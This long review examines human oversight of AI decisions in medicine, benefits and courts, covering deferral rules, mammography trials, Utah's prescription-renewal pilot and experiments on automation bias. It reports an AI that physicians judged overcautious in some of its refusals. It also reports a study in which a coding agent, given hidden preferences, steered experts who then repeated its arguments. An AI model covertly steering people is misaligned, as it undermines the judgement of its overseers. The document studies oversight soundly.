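Each error is 1 if that decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The constant k is the number of extra errors the organisation would accept to save a person the time of one review, so k = 0.05 means that it would accept one extra error to avoid 20 reviews. The best rule is to hand a case to a person whenever the AI's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than k.

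Suppose that k is 0.05 and that, on requests with old scanned records, the AI is wrong 20% of the time and physicians 5%. The system should send these requests to physicians, because 20% is more than the physicians' error rate plus k, which is 10%. On borderline questions about how severe a patient's symptoms are, the AI is wrong 35% of the time and physicians 40%. The system should leave these to the AI, although a well-calibrated confidence threshold would send them to physicians before the requests with scanned records, because the AI is wrong on them more often.

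Learning to defer could help with Ruth's case. This method trains the system on the AI's actual errors instead of its confidence, so the system could learn that the AI often makes mistakes on files with scanned pages, even when its confidence is high.

A system that learns which cases to hand to human reviewers needs correct answers for a broad mix of cases. An insurer that knows the right answer only for denials that patients appealed would be training it on a very unusual group. The system also needs data on how physicians decide without the AI. If the records come from physicians who mostly signed whatever the software recommended, their errors will look the same as the software's, and the system will have no basis for handing cases over. Even with good records, the rule may become outdated when reviewers leave, get busier or lose skills, and nobody checks the cases that the AI keeps.

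### Breast screening

Breast screening is the best-tested example of routing by AI, although its rules are simpler than learning to defer. In standard screening in Sweden and Germany, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. Most show no cancer, so software could save radiologists a lot of reading by identifying the examinations that need less attention.

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) lists the trial sites as Malmö and three other towns in southwest Sweden. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped radiologists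 detect suspicious findings.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on the German PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The study kept two readers for every woman. Its software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be clear, an alert showed the area the software had flagged and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

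The table compares the results. MASAI's figures for cancers found and workload come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and its recall figures come from an interim analysis of 80,033 women that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

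| | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, standard | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline | Not measured | Not measured |

The interval cancers are the most important result, because they include the cancers that the whole process missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, so AI-supported reading passed, but the trial doesn't establish that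 it reduces interval cancers.

AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The process as a whole therefore got better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it, rather than merely lowering the threshold for calling women back.

This is strong evidence for the combination that MASAI tested, but not for routing by itself. The trial changed the number of readers and gave them AI help at the same time, so the help may have made up for the missing second reader. A radiologist still read every examination, so the results don't show that low-scoring ones can safely go unread.

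There is also some reason to worry about cancers with low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software on past examinations from Norway. The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the other 55% of interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Some of them were probably not yet visible, so no routing rule could have helped. Still, a newer version improved only on the cancers that radiologists were already finding, giving the top score to 93.5% of those and 44.5% of the interval cancers.

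PRAIM is larger but was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and some read the "normal" examinations with it and then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and their estimates held up under several other methods. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that might never have caused harm, accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women.

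The safety net found cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed. Radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts flagged actual cancers.

The "normal" tags are harder to evaluate. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist reported through the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software had classified as normal, which is almost twice the rate. This difference would be expected if the tag made radiologists look less carefully, but the cancer counts are small and the groups were not randomised.

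Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, while recalls would have been 15.0% lower and detection 16.7% higher than in standard screening. The detection figure counts only cancers that somebody found, and without data on interval cancers, the number of cancers in the "normal" group remains unknown. A clinic can use the safety net's alert and still read every examination, so the safety net's 204 cancers are not a reason to stop reading the "normal" group.

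### Flagging errors in food benefits

Most organisations don't know which of their unreviewed decisions were wrong. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, is an exception because states must reinvestigate a random sample of cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses data from these reinvestigations to simulate different ways of choosing cases for review before payment. The question has become urgent for states because, from October 2027, those whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's benefit costs.

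One method uses a statistical model to rank cases by risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest cases for mistakes. Another uses an AI tool to read case documents and flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match a payslip. When the two methods are combined, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

The simulation included 27 jurisdictions with error rates of at least 6%. Combining risk scores with flags brought 26 of them below the threshold, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. Where both the combined approach and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

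These results depend on assumptions about reviewers. Chohlas-Wood assumes that searching one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors there. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. The AI tool is also hypothetical. It flags 80% of the errors it could detect from the documents, and 80% of its flags mark real errors.

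Much of the advantage of flags therefore depends on the study's assumptions. If ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time, risk scores alone cost 2.8 times as much as the combined approach, instead of seven times. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, risk scores alone cost 4.2 times as much. But the combined approach stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions under every alternative Chohlas-Wood tried, so the finding that it is cheaper seems fairly robust.

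A more worrying assumption is that reviewers never override a correct decision. One in five flags is false, and the simulated reviewers dismiss all of these, losing only time. The experts who checked EduPanel's scores objected to 10% of the correct ones. Chohlas-Wood doesn't test what happens if caseworkers make similar mistakes.

Flags also draw attention away from errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, reviewers who rely on flags alone run out of detectable errors before the state gets below the 6% threshold. The main combined approach has a related weakness, because reviewers who have checked a case's flags don't search the rest of it. A version that lets them search further gets all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, but usually costs more.

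The data cover only households that receive benefits. Underpayments count as errors, but families that the state wrongly turned away don't appear. A state that chose its rule for routing cases to human review by this measure could reduce its official error rate without finding any of those families.

### Withdrawing review in stages

An organisation can also start by reviewing every case and reduce review as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with software from Doctronic that renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow such renewals, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

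The pilot first limits the stakes by restricting what the software can do. It can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, and it can't handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counted 192 permitted drugs at the start, and the state has since removed one.

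Review then has three phases. In phase one, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Published accounts differ on how long this phase lasts. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* and the pharmacy benefit company Healthesystems report that it covers the first 250 patients, but Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals for each category of medication. Accounts of phase two also differ. Healthesystems reports that physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it is made, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a check of 10% of cases. Phase three relies on random samples.

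The difference between the two versions of phase one matters. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. A rate of 1.2% among 20,000 patients would mean 240 dangerous renewals. Reviewing 250 renewals in each category would give much better evidence, especially about drugs that few patients take.

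The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term and lets either party end the pilot at any time. It also requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI, with separate figures for approvals and denials. Separating them is sensible because excessive leniency could go unnoticed in a single figure.

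In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as accepted even if one of the two physicians had doubts. All these physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to its medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

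The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it overly cautious in 31% of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does this during phase one, a physician will see any mistaken approvals that result. With a 10% sample, physicians would see only about one in ten of them. It would therefore be safer to make such changes before reducing review, and to restart the count of reviewed cases after making them.

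In an April letter calling for the pilot's suspension, the Utah Medical Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, but this answers the objection only for phase one.

About seven months after the pilot began, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one. The pilot was still running under its agreement on 1 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The article describes a draft Utah law under which neither sampling nor after-the-fact checks would count as meaningful review, so the pilot's later phases could go ahead only under a special agreement with the state.

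Utah extended the approach in October by approving three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). It has also let an AI system write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

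## What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

When an AI output is wrong, the result depends on whether the reviewer notices the error and acts on it. In a well-known test of this, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

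| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, but they still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

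The radiologists also departed from almost a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying the AI. The last column is cq in the formula for errors after review, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers both catch and correct. By that formula, review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 28% of the time for the very experienced group, and about 51% for the inexperienced group. These thresholds are too high as predictions for a clinic, because BI-RADS is a graded scale and some of the departures may have been small.

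Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Part of the gap between the two columns may come from right suggestions helping them rather than wrong ones hurting them.

### How a wrong answer gets past a reviewer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Ruth's physician starts from a recommendation to deny and needs a reason to depart from it. *Do as AI say*, an experiment on diagnostic advice to physicians, suggests that advice can also draw people's attention to features that support it. Ruth's file has plenty of those. It documents one failed drug, the rule requires two, and a physician who checks both facts will find them correct.

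A reviewer may also search less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers judged 60 mammography cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. In those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

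The readers' eyes also settled on fewer points (0.44 per second instead of 0.47) and stayed on each for less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These differences are statistically significant but probably too small to explain such a large loss. The averages could hide a larger drop in attention to the cancer itself. Or the readers may have looked at the cancer, seen no mark on it and decided it was harmless.

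The same readers coped better with false alarms. On cases the tool had wrongly marked, they were right 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. The tool displays a score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, the tool made three marks with scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read unaided, but only two did when they could see the scores. Readers can inspect a false mark and dismiss it, but they have no mark to inspect when the tool misses a cancer. Ruth's missing letter is this second, more dangerous kind of mistake.

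Even a reviewer who notices a conflict may conclude that the AI is right. Novices seem especially prone to this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of the research, also reports that wrong advice misled experts and self-confident people less.

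Some reviewers accept recommendations they distrust. Participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), most of them nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They may have found the advice plausible, or too much trouble to check. Asking reviewers how sure they feel is also an unreliable way to find their errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy.

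Reviewers tend to become less vigilant over a long run of correct recommendations, and a heavy caseload makes it harder to look closely. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on. They may have been growing careless or getting used to the task, and reading times alone can't separate the two.

### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

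*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested whether people who know about these risks can resist them. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the advice, and everyone could also use conventional sources.

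Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had altered advice, so if the harm was confined to those three, the loss in them was about twice as large. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

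So the training did not fully protect physicians from the AI's errors. The trial had no untrained group, so whether the training helped at all is unknown. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a further safeguard with 72 physicians who had AI training.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. On this view, a mistaken colleague or textbook would have caused the same drop. The trial can't show which explanation is right because both groups received advice from an AI.

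A trial could settle the question by adding two groups who read the same texts, correct for one group and flawed for the other, but believe that a human specialist wrote them. If the errors lower scores equally under both labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If they lower scores more under the AI label, the difference is the effect specific to automation. A group with no advice would also be useful, because it would show whether flawed advice makes physicians do worse than they would alone or merely fails to help them.

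*Do as AI say* already includes the most important part of this design. Physicians in the experiment received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, and they often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice under both labels. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although the experiment didn't test fluent paragraphs from a language model, which may be more persuasive.

Whether advice is labeled as coming from an AI can still matter. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians rated it more highly when they thought it came from an AI. They were most accurate when the AI's advice came with marks on the X-ray. The label may therefore affect how much people gain from good advice, even if it makes little difference to how much bad advice hurts them.

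Automation bias, as defined so far, is a tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. This definition doesn't require people to trust machines more than colleagues, and a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if a human could have caused the same mistake. But the dispute matters for remedies. If any confident answer has this effect, warning reviewers about the particular weaknesses of AI will probably achieve little, and it makes more sense to change when and how they see the answer. One AI system can also give the same wrong advice to every reviewer in the company, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask.

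### When the outcomes contradict the AI

Reviewers who miss an error at first could still learn from what happens afterwards. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 self-reported physicians. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to how the patients responded. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

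In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally for all | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
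| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the average participant withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients labeled "low", which meant six or seven fewer recoveries. When the drug had no effect, participants still thought it was moderately effective, and more effective for the patients the AI had recommended.

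The participants' own choices helped hide the error from them. With the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a participant would see about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover and only about 14 of the "low" ones, because more of the "high" patients received an effective drug. The same participant would leave only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. Something similar could happen at an insurer that denies a drug to a group of patients because its software predicts that the drug won't help them. The insurer would seldom see any of those patients get better on it.

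Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may have been reasonable. The participants had no prior knowledge of the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. Physicians also learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the early decisions but a weaker one of the final ratings, which participants gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

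In the first experiment, participants' attitudes to AI did not detectably affect how they treated patients. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes when the researchers had not explicitly attributed the labels to an AI. Both results fit the view that people defer to classifications and advice whether or not they come from a machine.

### Distrust and selective agreement

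Reviewers can also reject good advice, a fault that researchers call algorithm aversion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% of those without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial's researchers suggested that some physicians wrote poor prompts and others dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but didn't test these explanations.

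Selective distrust of an AI is more troubling than uniform distrust, which would mostly lead reviewers to reject good advice. If reviewers follow the AI only when it agrees with their beliefs, its agreement makes those beliefs look objective. This risk is particularly serious in hiring and lending, where organisations present human review as a protection against discrimination.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested that protection in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were each shown 12 pairs of these people as job or loan applicants and chose one from each pair. The professionals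 earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, people followed the generic model about as little as the fair one. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the generic model still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model, which also led to discrimination against Italians.

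This result suggests that frequent overrides are not reliable evidence of independent judgement. The professionals disregarded the AI very often, but their overrides didn't specifically correct its bias. A weak influence in the same direction across thousands of choices was enough to carry the bias into their decisions.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair model to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when it matched their preferences. Their data seem to support a weaker claim, that the professionals brought their preferences into the review and the AI neither reduced nor increased the effect. People who said they preferred men or Germans chose them more often, but to about the same degree with either model as with no AI.

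The payments may also have discouraged people from correcting the bias, because they rewarded performance rather than fairness, and most participants would have earned more by following either model. Real employers may create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

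Results from other hiring studies are mixed. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations. But *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters made AI shortlists fairer. On a measure of gender fairness where higher is better, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 alone and 0.791 after recruiters chose from them. Recruiters who searched by hand without the recommendations scored 0.813, so those who used them removed much of the AI's bias but not quite all of it. Recruiters with the recommendations could also search beyond the AI's list, whereas the professionals in Gaudeul's experiment had to choose one of two applicants.

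### What planted errors can measure

Most of these experiments use errors that researchers planted or deliberately over-represented, since real ones are rare and often unknown. This method is good at establishing cause. Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to flawed or unaltered advice, so the flawed advice is by far the most likely reason for the lower scores. The method is much worse at estimating how many errors get past reviewers in routine use.

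The AI in these studies was wrong much more often than tools in clinical use are. It was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, in half of the cases for Qazi's second group, and in 28 of the 60 eye-tracking cases. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so reviewers at work may well miss a larger share of errors than these participants did.

The errors that researchers plant in experiments may also differ from real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong answer to a clear case, whereas an AI system in use is more likely to fail on a blurred image or an incomplete file, which may mislead the reviewer too. This would make reviewers look better in the laboratory than they are at work. On the other hand, participants who know that a wrong answer in an experiment harms nobody may check less carefully than they would for a real patient. It is hard to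 say which effect is stronger, and the balance probably differs between workplaces.

Another limitation of short written cases is that they usually contain everything the reader is supposed to need. A physician could do well on six of them without ever suspecting that a document is missing, and only that suspicion would have saved Ruth. But daily work gives reviewers information that experiments remove. The participants in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* had no medical histories, test results or course of illness to follow, any of which might have exposed a meaningless label.

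A session of an hour or two can't show what happens after reviewers have used the same tool for six months. To find out, an organisation has to put cases with known answers into their ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with old mammograms, or draw a blind audit sample.

### An assistant that cites its evidence

An experiment on court judgments avoided some of these problems by using real case files and mistakes an AI tool actually made. American courts can issue a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, as happens in most debt collection cases in Los Angeles. Court staff are then the main check on whether the debt collector's paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and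 the files average 55 pages.

That doesn't seem to be enough. The researchers audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that it should have refused 4% outright and reduced the amount in 10%. They also found that 32% contained errors the debt collector should have corrected first.

The Default Assistant uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to check each requirement. It retrieves the pages most likely to be relevant, and the model copies the relevant quotations and tables from them. A separate program checks that each passage is in the file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation ("satisfied" or "not satisfied") and an explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can click on a citation to open the original page.

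To test it, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen half used the assistant. They judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the other half, and took 26% less time. The gains were largest where the students had to look through many pages. The assistant reduced errors by 62% on the charge-off balance, which is the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt.

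These students clearly did better than students working without the assistant, but they may not have done better than the assistant alone. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant by itself was right about 93% of the time. The students added roughly one percentage point, which could be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but also accepted some that students without it had avoided.

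Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When unaided students rejected a charge-off balance, they were right 30% of the time, compared with 57% for students with the assistant. There is less evidence that the assistant helps people find real defects, because there were few to find. Among 18 reviews where the debt collector had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, the share caught rose from 61% to 94% with the assistant. Among 19 with a faulty debtor address, it fell slightly, from 68% to 63%.

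Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks in which a person can check an answer faster than they could produce it. This difference in speed seems a good explanation of why the students did better than the physicians with GPT-4. A student can check a quoted payment date by reading one highlighted line, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to repeat much of the diagnostic work. Worledge and colleagues also cite earlier research in which explanations of an AI's reasoning made people more likely to accept its mistakes, while evidence they could verify made them less likely to. But their own experiment can't isolate the value of citations because no group used the assistant without them.

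Citations are also least useful when the AI has overlooked something. A denial of Ruth's drug could accurately quote the record of her one documented failure, and her physician could click through and confirm the quote, but the old letter would still be unread.

The students had more than twice as much time per case as court staff have, and they used the assistant for only a few hours. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which could show whether staff still open the cited pages after the assistant has been right for months.

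## Changes to the review that have been tested

Training physicians on AI errors did not stop flawed advice from lowering their scores, so most proposed remedies change the review itself. A useful remedy has to make reviewers better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, not just more willing to object.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique, because it forces the reviewer to examine the evidence before getting any help.

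There is some reason to expect that having reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice would work, because it gives them a chance to notice that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The questions were designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the problem, but people with the advice still declined far less often than those without it.

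In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy directly with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They were told the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning.

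Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before classifying the sound. The other half classified it first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

When the AI was 90% accurate, participants using it were right only 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting everything it said. As the AI became less accurate, they overrode it often enough to do better than it did, but not often enough to match people working without it. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. But some participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's, and those first answers had not become significantly less accurate.

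Judging first brought no overall benefit. In the last of the four blocks, participants who judged first got 52% of their answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first. The groups' results changed in significantly different ways across the blocks, in the statistical sense. But individual scores varied so much that the gap in the last block, taken alone, could be due to chance.

Only six participants (12.5%), three in each group, reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5% said they had noticed changes in the system. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong in the last block could have got every sound right by choosing the other answer.

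Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own initial answers fell sooner than trust in the AI. The explanation seems plausible, because someone who believes the 96% figure would see repeated disagreement with the AI as evidence that they are bad at judging heart sounds.

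Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the experiment. Participants worked in a laboratory on one isolated task, with no patient to examine and little other clinical information. More than a third were still students. The AI's reliability fell quickly and in the same order for everyone, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. The results also can't show whether the wrong recommendations or the mismatched pictures caused most of the trouble in the last block. Fatigue and time pressure would probably make errors harder to catch in a clinic.

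A different kind of experiment also suggests that forming a view first gives limited protection. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of causes and effects, analyse data with an AI coding agent. For each of several decisions, the researchers secretly assigned the agent a preference for one of two defensible options. When a participant had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points. When participants later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Reviewers who are asked to write down their reasons may therefore repeat the AI's.

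An insurer could give the physician's first judgement more weight by recording it and sending every disagreement with the AI to a second physician. The recorded judgements would also give the insurer a regular supply of unaided decisions for the person-alone test. Schlicker and colleagues didn't test this version. They point out that judging first may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes longer.

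### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer spot a bad reason behind a bad answer. If the software reported finding only one failed drug, Ruth's physician might ask whether the file was complete. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A language model's explanation also isn't necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer, because it comes from the same process of generating plausible text as the answer.

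*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a Harvard Business School field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decided which of 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge should advance. They made some decisions alone, some with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale.

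Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI help, whether or not the AI gave a rationale. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. On objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts were as susceptible to the AI's influence as other evaluators.

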